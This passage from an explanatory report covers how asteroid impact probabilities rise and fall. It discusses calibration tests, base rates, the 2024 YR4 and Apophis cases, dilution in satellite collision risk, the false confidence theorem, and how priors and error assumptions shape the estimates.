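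With enough complete paths, analysts can check whether peaks are too frequent. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner did this for ESPN's forecasts of 8,276 basketball and 1,848 American football games. In basketball, 6.3% of games had a collapse so severe that it should occur in at most 5%. They found no such excess in football. Too few asteroids have reached a high enough impact probability for such a test.

### How much the number should move

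Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found that for a calibrated estimate, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%.

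The proof for one step from p to P uses only the fact that the average of P is p. The expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty turn out to be the same expression:

E[(P − p)²] = E[P²] − p²

p(1 − p) − E[P(1 − P)] = E[P²] − p²

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with two coin tosses. The chance that both land heads is 25% at the start. A head followed by a tail takes the estimate to 50% and then to zero, the same pattern as in the asteroid case. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Two heads produce the same movement, because the second change, from 50% to 100%, is the same size. If the first toss is a tail, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

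Applying this to 2024 YR4 may give the misleading impression that astronomers revised their estimate too timidly. Sky at Night Magazine lists successive figures of 1.2% (from ESA), 2.3% (from NASA), 2.6%, 3.1%, 1.5%, 0.28% and 0.005%. The squared changes add up to about 0.0006, only a twentieth of the reduction in uncertainty, measured as the fall of about 0.0118 in p(1 − p).

But the rule is about averages, and a typical path can be far from the average. With 64 positions and nightly halving, the expected movement is 0.0154. For half of the asteroids, the estimate drops to zero on the first night, a movement of 0.00024. For the asteroid that hits, the movement is 0.33. More than half of the expected movement comes from the sixth night, when only two of the 64 asteroids could still hit and the estimate for each moves by 50 percentage points. You therefore can't tell from one ordinary path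 whether the estimates move by the right amount on average.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that this holds generally for small movements. However little a path moves, a calibrated forecaster could have had a high probability of producing it. A single path with a large movement can be evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a movement more than 20 times the initial uncertainty. For an estimate that starts at 1.2%, that threshold is a total of 0.24, about 400 times the total for 2024 YR4.

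The rule works best on large collections of estimates. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. For prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Testing asteroid estimates would require many cases that climb to high probabilities, because these account for so much of the expected movement.

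### Should the odds depend only on the asteroid's size?

In *A posteriori reading of Virtual Impactors impact probability* (2002), Germano D'Abramo, an astrophysicist in Rome, rejected the usual reading of the published odds. The odds for a new asteroid change with every batch of observations, so it is unclear which value people should believe. Even the first value might have been different if telescopes had found the asteroid at another time of year. D'Abramo proposed a question that doesn't depend on when the asteroid was found or which estimate is used: if all one knows is that an asteroid is on the risk list, how likely is its impact probability to end at 100%?

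The answer is a ratio of two long-run counts:

class hit rate = impacts per year ÷ new risk-list entries per year

Both counts cover asteroids of about the same size. D'Abramo calls this ratio W, but this report calls it the "class hit rate" because W also stands for the width of the collision zone. The ratio falls as monitoring systems list more asteroids that turn out to be harmless, an effect D'Abramo likens to crying wolf.

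D'Abramo later returned to the argument in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, which estimates the ratio from six years of entries on NASA's list. For asteroids as large as Apophis, then estimated at about 300 metres across, the ratio is less than one in a million. The published odds for Apophis reached one in 38 in December 2004, more than 26,000 times higher. D'Abramo concluded that the class hit rate is the "proper" impact probability of a new asteroid, and that it would have given an early sign of how the Apophis alarm was likely to end.

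Apophis will miss Earth in 2029, but this one success is weak support for a rule that gives every large asteroid almost no chance of hitting. Such a rule will be right nearly every time, whether or not it uses the evidence well.

If the published odds are calibrated, the first published odds of every asteroid in a size class add up to the expected number of impacts among those asteroids. Dividing that sum by the number of asteroids gives the class hit rate, so D'Abramo's figure, which was supposed to replace the published odds, is their average.

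Using this average for a single asteroid ignores what astronomers know about it. The class hit rate for the 64 asteroids in the table is 1.56% on every night. After five nights, 62 of them are at zero and two are at 50%, one of which will hit. Giving each asteroid a 1.56% chance would still be correct on average, but it would no longer distinguish the two that might hit from the 62 known to be safe.

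The problem is worse when an impact is nearly certain. D'Abramo's ratio depends on an asteroid's size and not on its odds of impact, so it would give a 300-metre asteroid a probability of less than one in a million even if the published odds were 99%.

D'Abramo also cites 2008 TC3, an asteroid a few metres across that struck Earth about 20 hours after its discovery. The monitoring systems gave it a nearly 100% probability of impact, and the class hit rate for its size was also close to 100%. This agreement is weak support because the calculation assumes that surveys find every asteroid that will hit, and D'Abramo concedes that they miss many that are too small and faint. If most impactors of this size never reach the risk list, the listed ones hit far less often than the calculated rate.

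As the estimate changes, the latest value should be believed because it uses the most data. *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, discusses a theorem that supports this choice. If people update their beliefs consistently and the information costs nothing, a decision made after learning something is never worse, in expectation, than one made without it.

D'Abramo's argument is right for someone who knows only that a large asteroid has joined the risk list. That person should base their estimate on the fraction of such asteroids that hit Earth, which is tiny. And if better telescopes add hundreds of asteroids to the list each year, the additions don't put Earth in more danger.

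Base rates can also show that published odds are too high. If the average published odds in a class were far above the class hit rate, the odds would be miscalibrated, perhaps because of the prior used in the orbit fits. But D'Abramo's one in a million is too low for this check, because it divides a year's impacts by a year's entries while surveys are still cataloguing the asteroids for the first time. Each entry covers possible impacts over roughly the next hundred years. If surveys found a whole size class in 20 years, the entries from those years would include a century's worth of impactors, and the share that hit would be five times D'Abramo's ratio.

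The p/x bound gives a fairer check. By D'Abramo's formula, asteroids at least 300 metres across strike Earth about once in 44,000 years, so the expected number of such impacts in a century is about 0.0023. If the published odds are calibrated, the expected number of these asteroids that ever reach odds of one in 38 should be at most 38 times as large, or about 0.09. The chance of a case like Apophis among all the large asteroids that might hit within the century was therefore at most about 9%. That is low enough to justify checking the inputs, but nowhere near low enough to justify replacing one in 38 with one in a million.

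## What happened to the estimates for 2024 YR4, Apophis and asteroids that hit?

The strip model shows how an impact probability can rise before it falls to near zero. Finding out whether real estimates do this, and how often, requires checking past cases. For large asteroids, there are essentially two, 2024 YR4 and Apophis.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

The ATLAS survey telescope in Río Hurtado, Chile, found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid had passed Earth two days earlier, at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon, and was growing fainter. The three monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact in 2032. Borzych recounts that they put its probability at about 0.05% and that their estimates agreed to within 20%.

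JPL recomputed the orbit almost every day from then on. The table shows some of its results for the encounter of 22 December 2032.

| Date of JPL's result | Best estimate of distance from Earth's centre (km) | Standard error (km) | Impact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | 2,550,000 | 3,200,000 | 0.14% |
| 22 January | 100,000 | 1,120,000 | 0.52% |
| 27 January | 7,000 | 535,000 | 1.2% |
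| 31 January | 70,000 | 400,000 | 1.6% |
| 2 February | 277,000 | 350,000 | 1.4% |
| 6 February | 88,000 | 273,000 | 2.3% |
| 10 February | 168,000 | 237,000 | 2.1% |
| 17 February | 148,000 | 160,000 | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 120,000 | 153,000 | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 200,000 | 126,000 | 1.5% |

The standard error shrank with each row, while the best estimate moved irregularly. With a W of 16,700 kilometres, applying the bell-curve formula to the two columns of distances gives probabilities within about a tenth of a percentage point of the published ones.

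In mid-January, around the first full moon after the discovery, Farnocchia told NASA's planetary defence office that the impact probability would probably reach 1% in late February or early March. Borzych also reproduces a chart in which Farnocchia put the chance of passing 1% at 70%. The probability reached 1% about three weeks earlier than forecast, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with Sentry's estimate at the time, which was about 0.16%. A calibrated estimate of 0.16% has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching 1%. Either the published figure was lower than the simulations implied, or the forecast was too confident. The chart may also date from slightly later. A 70% chance is possible once the estimate reaches 0.7%, and Sentry's figure passed that level on 23 January.

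Two days before that, the Very Large Telescope in Chile had supplied precise positions for the asteroid that pushed the estimate towards 1%. All three centres' estimates passed 1% on 27 January. On 29 January, with the probability at 1.3%, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent out its first notice of a possible impact outside an exercise.

The probability then dipped from 1.7% on 1 February to 1.4% on 2 February, as the best estimate of the asteroid's path jumped to 277,000 kilometres from Earth's centre. This happened to be almost exactly the real path, but nobody could have known that with a standard error of 350,000 kilometres. Four days later, new data had moved the best estimate back towards Earth, and ESA's figure was 1.8% and Sentry's 2.3%. The expected collapse in the probability did not start until two and a half weeks after the dip.

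Moonlight stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). Sentry's estimate barely changed that week. By the end of the week, the asteroid had faded to magnitude 24, about a thousand times fainter than on the night of its discovery, and only large telescopes could still measure its position well.

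The record figure of 18 February came from two new positions, one from the Nordic Optical Telescope in the Canary Islands and one from the Magdalena Ridge Observatory in New Mexico. They brought Sentry's estimate to 3.1%, ESA's to 2.8% and NEODyS's to 2.3%. That evening, Farnocchia told NASA that positions from the Lowell Discovery Telescope in Arizona would lower the estimate to 2.5%.

By the next day the probability was 1.5%. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the agency's own figure overnight. NASA reported that observations from the night of 19–20 February lowered the probability to 0.28%, and JPL's simulations indicated that it was unlikely to rise again. On 24 February IAWN announced a probability of 0.004%, or one chance in 26,000. Most of the measurements behind the drop came from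 some of the largest optical telescopes on Earth, including the Very Large Telescope, the two Gemini telescopes and the Keck Observatory. The James Webb Space Telescope did not contribute, because it first observed the asteroid on 8 March.

The climb lasted more than seven weeks because the useful data arrived slowly. Unlike a telescope, radar measures an asteroid's distance directly, but only while the asteroid is close. The most powerful asteroid radar, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020. Farnocchia told Borzych that by 2 January it could have matched the precision that optical tracking reached only after the last observation in May. The standard error would have been about 23,000 kilometres, and Earth is about 12 times that distance from the asteroid's true path. The probability would then have dropped to almost nothing within a week of the discovery, and the public would probably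 never have heard of 2024 YR4. Whether an estimate climbs for long therefore depends on the observers' equipment as well as the asteroid's orbit.

As the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell sharply, the probability that it would hit the Moon rose. NASA put the lunar probability at 0.8% on 19 February 2025, 1% after the following night and 1.7% on 24 February. It reached 4.3% before Webb's observations in February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the observations also ruled out a remote possibility of an Earth impact in 2047, two years before ground-based telescopes could have seen the asteroid again.

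### Apophis and the images from March 2004

The estimate for Apophis rose in a similar way, in less than a week. Astronomers observed the asteroid on two nights in June 2004, lost it, and found it again in December. On 23 December, JPL gave it one chance in 300 of hitting Earth on 13 April 2029. A day later the figure was 1.6%, and on 27 December it reached 2.7%. Apophis is more than 300 metres across, so the same probability meant much greater danger than it did for 2024 YR4.

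The alert ended that same day because Apophis was found in images that Spacewatch, an asteroid survey at the University of Arizona, had taken in March 2004, three months before the asteroid's discovery. The images extended the record of observations from six months to nine, which was enough to exclude an impact in 2029. Some possible impacts in later decades stayed on the risk lists with much smaller probabilities until radar observations in 2021 ruled out the last of them.

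Without those images, the estimate might have climbed much further. Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from Earth's centre, closer than geostationary satellites. On the target plane, which shows where the asteroid would pass if Earth did not pull on it, the distance is about 48,000 kilometres. Because the asteroid approaches at only 5.8 kilometres per second, gravity widens Earth's disc on that plane to about 27,600 kilometres. The formula for the peak then gives 0.242 × 27,600/48,000, or about 14%. The estimate would have reached about that level, even though the asteroid was going to miss, if the standard error had shrunk gradually with the best estimate on the true path.

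Astronomers looked for a similar shortcut in 2025. If 2024 YR4 was going to hit Earth in 2032, it must have followed a particular path in earlier years, so they could work out where it would appear in old images. The asteroid had been at its brightest in 2016. On 2 September of that year, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona had taken four images that covered about 30% of its possible positions, including those that led to a collision. Several people examined the images and found nothing.

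This should have counted against an impact, but it was unclear by how much. The asteroid would have been close to the faintest brightness the images could record, so it might have been there without showing. Micheli and colleagues explain that the images therefore failed the formal conditions for excluding an impact. As an illustration, if the images had a 50% chance of showing the asteroid when it was in the area they covered, they would be blank in 50% of the cases that end in a hit and about 85% of those that end in a miss. Blank images would then lower an impact probability of 1.2% to about 0.7%. The centres did not make this adjustment. In his presentation of 4 February, Farnocchia advised using such images only as a last resort, because they are hard to interpret. The published figures therefore left out some evidence for a miss, but avoided relying on a guess about how sensitive the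 images were. Deen and Lam later reported possible detections of the asteroid in another survey's images from 2016.

### Archived images can also raise the odds

In December 2007, JPL estimated that the asteroid 2007 WD5, about 50 metres across, had one chance in 75 of hitting Mars at the end of January. Astronomers then found it in images taken twelve days before its discovery. This time the old images raised the estimate, to about one in 25. The rise lasted little more than a week, about as long as the final rise for 2024 YR4. By 9 January, further observations had reduced the odds to one in 10,000.

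Old images of 2007 WD5 and Apophis shortened the strip of possible positions for each asteroid. Mars was still inside the shortened strip for 2007 WD5, but Earth was outside the one for Apophis. Nobody could have said beforehand which way old images would move either estimate.

Most alarms peak much lower than the one for 2024 YR4. 2025 FA22, an asteroid roughly a hundred metres across, reached level 1 on the Torino Scale on 25 April 2025 and returned to level 0 within days. Deen and Lam put its impact probability at one in 8,300, or 0.012%, before observations excluded a collision. That was far below the 1% that 2024 YR4 had passed three months earlier, and 2025 FA22 got its rating largely because of its size.

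### Asteroids that hit

The estimated impact probability for an asteroid on a collision course should keep rising. Astronomers have seen this only in small asteroids. By September 2026 they had found 13 asteroids in space that went on to hit Earth, including one from May 2026 whose impact no instrument has confirmed. All were less than 10 metres across, and warning times ranged from under two hours to just under 21 hours.

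The first was 2008 TC3, about four metres across. The Mount Lemmon Survey in Arizona discovered it on the morning of 6 October 2008, Greenwich time, and it exploded over the Nubian Desert in Sudan 20 hours later with the energy of about a thousand tons of TNT. Its impact probability was close to 100% from early on because an error in the measured position had less than a day to grow, compared with eight years for 2024 YR4. The uncertainty region for 2008 TC3 was therefore small from the start, and most of the rise from a low probability to near certainty happened before anyone had a figure to publish.

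In a few of the later cases, we can see part of the rise in the estimate. In November 2022, JPL's Scout system, which checks newly reported asteroids, received the first positions of 2022 WJ1 and within minutes calculated a 25% chance that it would hit Earth. The estimate rose to 100% as more positions came in. The asteroid, less than a metre across, burned up over Ontario three and a half hours after its discovery.

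These climbs took minutes or hours. No one has watched the estimate for a large asteroid rise from 1% to 10% to certainty over weeks or months, as the strip model predicts for a hit. That isn't evidence against the model, because objects the size of 2024 YR4 hit Earth only about once in 5,000 years and systematic impact monitoring is less than 30 years old. Even if surveys had found every such object years in advance, the chance of a slow climb to 100% in that time would have been well under 1%.

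Comparing the 13 hits with the two large misses does not give a success rate, since the 13 are on the list because they hit. Calculating one would also require counting the small asteroids that had equally high estimates and then missed.

### How typical is a rise before the fall?

Official descriptions differ in emphasis. ESA presents an early rise as common. Borzych writes that the probability may rise after discovery but will usually fall as more observations come in, and treats the long rise for 2024 YR4 as an exception.

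Neither JPL nor ESA appears to have published a count of how many impact probabilities rose before the asteroids were removed from JPL's Sentry table, or by how much. Such a count would settle the matter, but it would require the history of each estimate, and JPL's published list of removals gives only the outcome.

The bell-curve formula is a rough substitute. With a fixed best estimate, the probability rises at first only if Earth starts within one standard error of it, so the frequency of early rises depends on how often Earth starts that close when an asteroid is newly listed. Nearly all listed asteroids will miss, and their best estimates are unrelated to Earth's place on the strip. Earth is therefore about as likely to be three standard errors from the best estimate as half of one.

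The list covers only part of this range, because Sentry-II cannot reliably assess odds below a few in ten million. If an asteroid's impact probability would be one in 1,000 with the best estimate exactly on Earth, it stays above that limit until Earth is about four standard errors from the estimate. Roughly a quarter of such asteroids therefore start within one standard error. If the probability with the estimate on Earth would be only one in 100,000, it falls below the limit at about 2.6 standard errors, so nearly two-fifths start within one.

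By this estimate, the probability rises first for a large minority of listed asteroids and falls from the beginning for the majority. These shares are approximate, because the best estimate also changes and can move an asteroid from one group to the other, but they suggest that ESA and Borzych are both right. The asteroids that start within one standard error of Earth also tend to have the highest probabilities, so specialists who watch the top of the list will often see a rise.

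The public sees an even more selective sample. Suppose 1,000 asteroids each start with a calibrated impact probability of 0.05%, as 2024 YR4 did, and newspapers report only those that reach 1%. By the p/x bound, at most 50 are likely to reach 1%, and the probability for each of those must rise at least twentyfold. The expected number of impacts among all 1,000 is 0.5, so about 99% of the reported cases end at zero. Newspaper readers would see a rise followed by a fall nearly every time, although at least 950 of the 1,000 asteroids probably never reached 1%.

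The real numbers are lopsided in the same way. Most asteroids that reach level 1 drop back with little notice, whereas 2024 YR4 was the subject of well over 100 media reports, counting only those that drew on NASA's staff or information. This selective attention explains why the rise looks universal, but it doesn't weaken the case for taking a high figure seriously, because a calibrated 1% still means a 1 in 100 chance of impact, however many other asteroids dropped off the list earlier.

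### What two misses can test

If the peak impact estimates of 3.1% for 2024 YR4 and 2.7% for Apophis were right, the chance that both would miss was 0.969 × 0.973, or 94%. If the true risks had been a tenth of those, the chance would have been 99.4%, so the two misses favour the lower risks over the published ones by a factor of only 1.05. If the true risks had been ten times as high, at 31% and 27%, the chance would have been 50%. The two misses are therefore slight evidence against a gross underestimate, but they can't show whether the estimates were too high.

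We can identify a peak only in hindsight, so a better test is to choose a threshold in advance and use the first estimate above it. With a threshold of 1%, the first estimates above it were 1.2% for 2024 YR4 and 1.6% for Apophis. These imply a 97% chance that both asteroids would miss Earth, which leads to the same conclusion as using the peaks.

Similar calculations for the Moon and Mars add two more cases, at 4.3% and about 4%. If the estimates were calibrated, all four cases would be misses about 87% of the time. At 3% each, the chance of every case being a miss would not fall below 5% until there were 99 cases. At the present pace of two large asteroids in about 20 years, that would take about a thousand years. New telescopes will shorten that time. Borzych reports that experts expect the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor to add between several level 1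 cases a year and one a month, though the same telescopes may also rule out many of them quickly.

Astronomers can test the estimates faster on any asteroid they track for long enough, without waiting for it to come near Earth. They use the best estimate and standard error behind the impact probability to predict where the asteroid will appear in the next telescope image. If the stated errors are right, about 68% of later measurements should fall within one standard error of the prediction, after allowing for the error of the new measurement. In February 2026, Webb found 2024 YR4 half a standard error from the position JPL had predicted from the 2025 data.

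One good prediction is weak evidence that the method works, but astronomers can also check it against thousands of harmless asteroids. This check tests some impact probabilities better than others. On 18 February 2025, Earth was 0.8 standard errors from the best estimate, near the middle of the bell curve. Measurements often land there, so an error in that part of the curve would soon be noticed. By the time the impact probability was 0.004%, Earth was roughly four standard errors away. Very few measurements land that far out, and a small mistake about how often large errors occur could change the probability by a large factor.

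## When does a low early estimate only reflect poor data?

On 6 January 2025, JPL gave 2024 YR4 a 0.14% chance of hitting Earth. The data available that day could not have produced a much higher figure, even for an asteroid that was going to hit. The standard error was 3,200,000 kilometres, so with the best estimate exactly on Earth, the formula still gives only 16,700/(3,200,000 × 2.507), or 0.21%.

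The worst data can give the lowest estimate. In the formula, the distance factor is never more than 1, so the impact probability cannot exceed the concentration factor, W/(s√(2π)). This ceiling approaches zero as the standard error s grows. Multiplying s by ten lowers the ceiling to 0.021%, and multiplying it by a hundred lowers it to 0.0021%.

Large measurement error lowers a computed collision probability without providing any evidence of safety. Specialists in satellite collisions call this dilution. An asteroid's impact probability is diluted while Earth lies within one standard error of the best estimate, because a smaller error would then raise the probability. JPL's impact probability for 2024 YR4 was still diluted when it peaked on 18 February, but was no longer diluted on 19 February.

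### Dilution in satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators routinely see dilution, where a collision probability is low only because the data are poor. NASA's usual rule is to move a satellite when its probability of colliding with another object exceeds 1 in 10,000. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) describes how a typical warning develops. It first appears seven to ten days before the possible collision, when the predicted positions are very uncertain and the probability is low. The probability rises as new tracking data arrive, peaks, and then usually drops sharply. Operators therefore wait as long as they safely can before deciding whether to move the satellite.

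Dilution is more severe for satellites than for asteroids. An asteroid's strip is usually narrower than Earth's disc, so only the error along the strip matters. A satellite is much smaller than its uncertainty region in both directions on the target plane. If the error s is the same in both directions and much larger than R, the combined radius of the two objects, the probability is

P = R²/(2s²) · exp(−d²/(2s²))

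When the best estimate is a direct hit (d = 0), doubling the error cuts the probability to a quarter, whereas for an asteroid it would only halve it. If two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and the error is one kilometre, a predicted direct hit has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and under NASA's rule the operator would do nothing.

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the problem to judging whether two cars in a large car park are next to each other. If one is near the east side and the other near the west side, they are not. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not next to each other either, but better information could easily show that they are. Hejduk and colleagues therefore treat a low probability as a sign of safety only when the error in the position estimates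 is small, and draw no conclusion from it when the error is large.

Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, calculated what share of real collisions the 1-in-10,000 rule would catch a day ahead, using tracking records from 2021 to 2024. On average, it would catch 71% of collisions with tracked objects for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi space telescope. It would miss the rest because large errors keep the probability below the threshold.

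### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson argued in 2019 that dilution is one case of a general problem, which they called false confidence. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into ordinary probabilities, where the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%. For every such method, there is some false claim that it will usually rate as very probable. Carmichael and Williams stress in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) that this holds however strictly one defines "usually" and "very probable".

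In the satellite example, the false claim is that two satellites on a collision course will miss. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated a simple version. Two satellites collide if they come within 2 units of each other, and their true distance is 1.99, so they collide. For each level of measurement error, Cunen and colleagues generated 100,000 measurements and computed the probability of a miss from each. The larger the error, the higher the average probability of a miss. With an error of 10 units, the computed probability of a miss is at least 98% for every possible measurement.

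Cunen and colleagues prefer a number they call the confidence in a collision. If the measured distance is 5 units and the error is 2.5, the usual method gives a collision probability of just under 5%, while their confidence in a collision is 22%. The 22% is the chance of measuring a distance of 5 or more when the satellites are really 2 units apart. It shows how well the data fit a collision but doesn't account for how rare collisions are, so it doesn't mean 22% of such cases end in one.

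Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief updated with evidence, reply that a low probability is correct when collisions are rare and little is known. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the theorem to a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would reasonably but wrongly have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside a tiny circle around the spot it hit. Ryan Martin, who helped develop the theorem, accepts in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) that very broad false claims give "trivial cases of false confidence".

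The Bayesian is asking how many of the cases with a given estimate end in a collision, while Balch, Martin and Ferson are asking how many of the collisions produce a warning. Calibrated estimates do not guarantee that collisions will produce warnings. Suppose an operator sees 20,000 close approaches, each with a collision probability of 1 in 20,000. If the estimates are calibrated, about one approach will end in a collision. But the operator never moves a satellite, so the rule misses every collision in the group.

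Analysts using the Bayesian method also can't become more confident of safety by making their data worse. Another comment under the same post points out that if a satellite seems to be on a collision course and its sensor then starts to fail, the operator doesn't become more confident of a miss, because the earlier measurements still count. Dilution misleads people mainly when they treat a low probability as proof of safety. Cunen and colleagues note that experienced analysts avoid this by using high probabilities to identify danger, without treating low ones as guarantees.

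The Bayesian reply also depends on the prior. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation assumes that, before any tracking, every possible miss distance and direction on the target plane is equally likely. This is a natural way to express ignorance, but real close approaches may be spread less evenly. If they are, the probabilities won't match the long-run frequency of collisions. As a check, Morris and colleagues combined the probabilities for two satellites over several years and compared the results with a model of space debris. The two roughly agreed for NOAA 20. For ICESat-2, the combined probability was much higher than the model's, although they had expected any error to make it too low.

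### Reporting the highest probability beside the current one

In 2005 S. Alfano proposed a remedy for dilution: keep the estimated miss distance fixed, shrink the assumed error step by step, and record the highest probability. Hejduk and colleagues give two examples from NASA's archive. In one, the current probability was about 1 in 160 million and the maximum was 1 in 220,000, well below the threshold for moving a satellite. In the other, the current probability was 1 in 1.4 million, but the maximum was 1 in 2,200. Both current probabilities look negligible, and only the maximum shows that the second case could become serious.

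For an asteroid, the maximum is the peak of the formula, 0.242 · W/d, until the error has shrunk past the turning point. After that it is simply the current probability. Applied to JPL's results for 2024 YR4, the method gives:

| Date in 2025 | Impact probability | Highest probability with the best estimate fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| 22 January | 0.52% | 4.0% |
| 27 January | 1.2% | at least 45% |
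| 2 February | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 6 February | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.5% |

On 22 January, the second number would have been a useful warning that the probability could rise several times over. On 6 January it would have been badly misleading, because the probability later reached about 20 times the supposed maximum. The method assumes that new data will shrink the error without moving the best estimate, but the best estimate for 2024 YR4 moved by more than two million kilometres in two weeks. Hejduk and colleagues raise the same objection for satellites. The simulations that Farnocchia presented in February 2025 avoid this weakness by letting the best estimate move.

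Using the maximum to trigger action would also mean more manoeuvres. In the records of twelve NASA satellites, Hejduk and colleagues found 48 close approaches that required a manoeuvre two days ahead under the usual rule, and 95 when they used the maximum. They recommended against the change. Publishing the maximum beside the current probability would not require any extra manoeuvres.

*NEOForCE* (Vavilov and Hestroffer, 2025) describes a new asteroid monitoring system that uses a different maximum to save computing time. For each sample orbit that might lead to a collision, the system computes the impact probability as if Earth were exactly at the asteroid's predicted position, then reduces it according to how far the orbit is from the best fit. If the result is below 5 in 100 million, the system drops that possible impact. This calculation keeps the error at its present size, so the maximum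 is also subject to dilution. The current estimate can't exceed this maximum, but better data could raise the estimate above it.

### When the prior decides the answer

In the first hour after an asteroid's discovery, the prior can matter more than the data. A few images taken minutes apart show the asteroid's position and motion across the sky, but reveal almost nothing about its distance or how fast it is approaching. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli, 2015) describes a method that tries a grid of distances and approach speeds. For each combination, the method finds the orbit that best fits the images, then weights it by the quality of the fit and by a prior.

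They compared three priors. The uniform prior treats every distance and approach speed on the grid as equally likely. The population prior uses a model of how many asteroids of each size follow each kind of orbit. The Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical formula, gives more weight to distances where a small change would noticeably alter the observations, which in practice favours asteroids close to Earth. The table shows the result each prior would have given for 2008 TC3, the asteroid that exploded over Sudan 20 hours after it was discovered.

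| Observations | Assumed error (arcseconds) | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 over 43 minutes | 0.5 | 63% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 over 43 minutes | 1.0 | 67% | 0.37% | 0.35% |
| 7 over 99 minutes | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 over 99 minutes | 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 96% |

For an asteroid that was about to hit, the choice of prior changes the impact probability estimated from four observations by a factor of 26, or nearly 200 if the assumed error is doubled. Doubling the error also dilutes the probability under the uniform prior, cutting it to a twelfth. After three more observations, the choice of prior made almost no difference.

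The Jeffreys prior came closest to the truth here, but it also produces many false alarms. For 2015 BU92, a harmless asteroid in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, it gave a 17% chance of impact from the first three observations. The uniform prior gave 0.007% and the population prior less than one in a billion. Farnocchia and colleagues therefore avoid the Jeffreys prior. They regard the population prior as the most faithful of the three, but worry that a small impactor might have an orbit to which the population model gives a very low probability. They find that the uniform prior works well in practice.

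They also suggest that telescopes should quickly follow up any new object with an impact probability above 0.1%. All six figures for the first four observations of 2008 TC3 exceed that threshold. A threshold this low suits early estimates, because the right response to a diluted figure is usually to get more data.

Poor data can also make an estimate too high. The first four observations of 2004 AS1 contained unusually large errors that made the asteroid look much closer than later observations showed it to be. With an assumed error of 1 arcsecond, the three priors gave impact probabilities between 8% and 22%. With 1.5 arcseconds, the uniform and population priors would have given only about 1%. Large errors reliably lower an impact probability only when the calculation allows for them.

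### How large are the errors?

Even with hundreds of observations, the estimated probability can depend on how accurate analysts assume each one is. In early January 2025, NASA's estimate of the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 was five times ESA's, mainly because the two agencies made different assumptions about the errors in the observations. Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested new assumptions in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*. They sorted the observations into three groups by the asteroid's brightness, measured how widely each group scattered around the fitted orbit, and rescaled the assumed errors to match.

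The effect of the new weights depended on how outliers were treated. When observations more than three standard errors from the fitted orbit were rejected, the new weights kept the impact probability below 0.5% throughout. With the data up to 19 February, it dropped from 2.8% under the usual weights to 0.011%. When every observation was kept, the new weights raised the probability on eight of the ten dates tested. For 19 February, it rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, about 450 times the figure obtained with the new weights when outliers were rejected.

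Vavilov and colleagues emphasise the low figures and consider them more reliable. This view has some support, because with outliers rejected, the new weights predicted later observations better than the usual weights on seven of the ten dates. But without rejection, they also did better on eight of the ten. For the 19 February data, both versions improved the predictions, although one cut the impact probability to almost nothing and the other raised it by more than half.

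The 0.011% is also open to doubt, because Vavilov and colleagues discarded 105 of 429 observations, about a quarter, to get it. If the new, smaller errors were right and followed a bell curve, only about 1% of observations should have been far enough off to be discarded. The asteroid's eventual miss doesn't show that the 0.011% was right, since a miss was likely at 5.1% too. Unlike a diluted estimate, which is low because the data are poor, the 0.011% is low because it assumes that the data are very good. If that assumption is wrong, the figure is too low.

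### The same number from strong and weak evidence

Suppose the best estimate is that an asteroid will miss Earth by 280,000 kilometres, about the distance now expected for 2024 YR4. Its impact probability is about 0.1% whether the standard error is 6,700,000 kilometres or 96,000 kilometres. With the larger error, the probability is low because the data are too poor to show much, whereas with the smaller one it is low because Earth is almost three standard errors from the best estimate.

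If the best estimate stays where it is and the error halves, the first probability doubles to 0.2% and could keep rising to 1.4%, while the second falls to less than one in 100 million. Both initial probabilities can still be calibrated, and each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%. But the first will probably rise as the data improve, whereas the second will probably fall to almost nothing, with a small chance of a large jump if the best estimate moves towards Earth.

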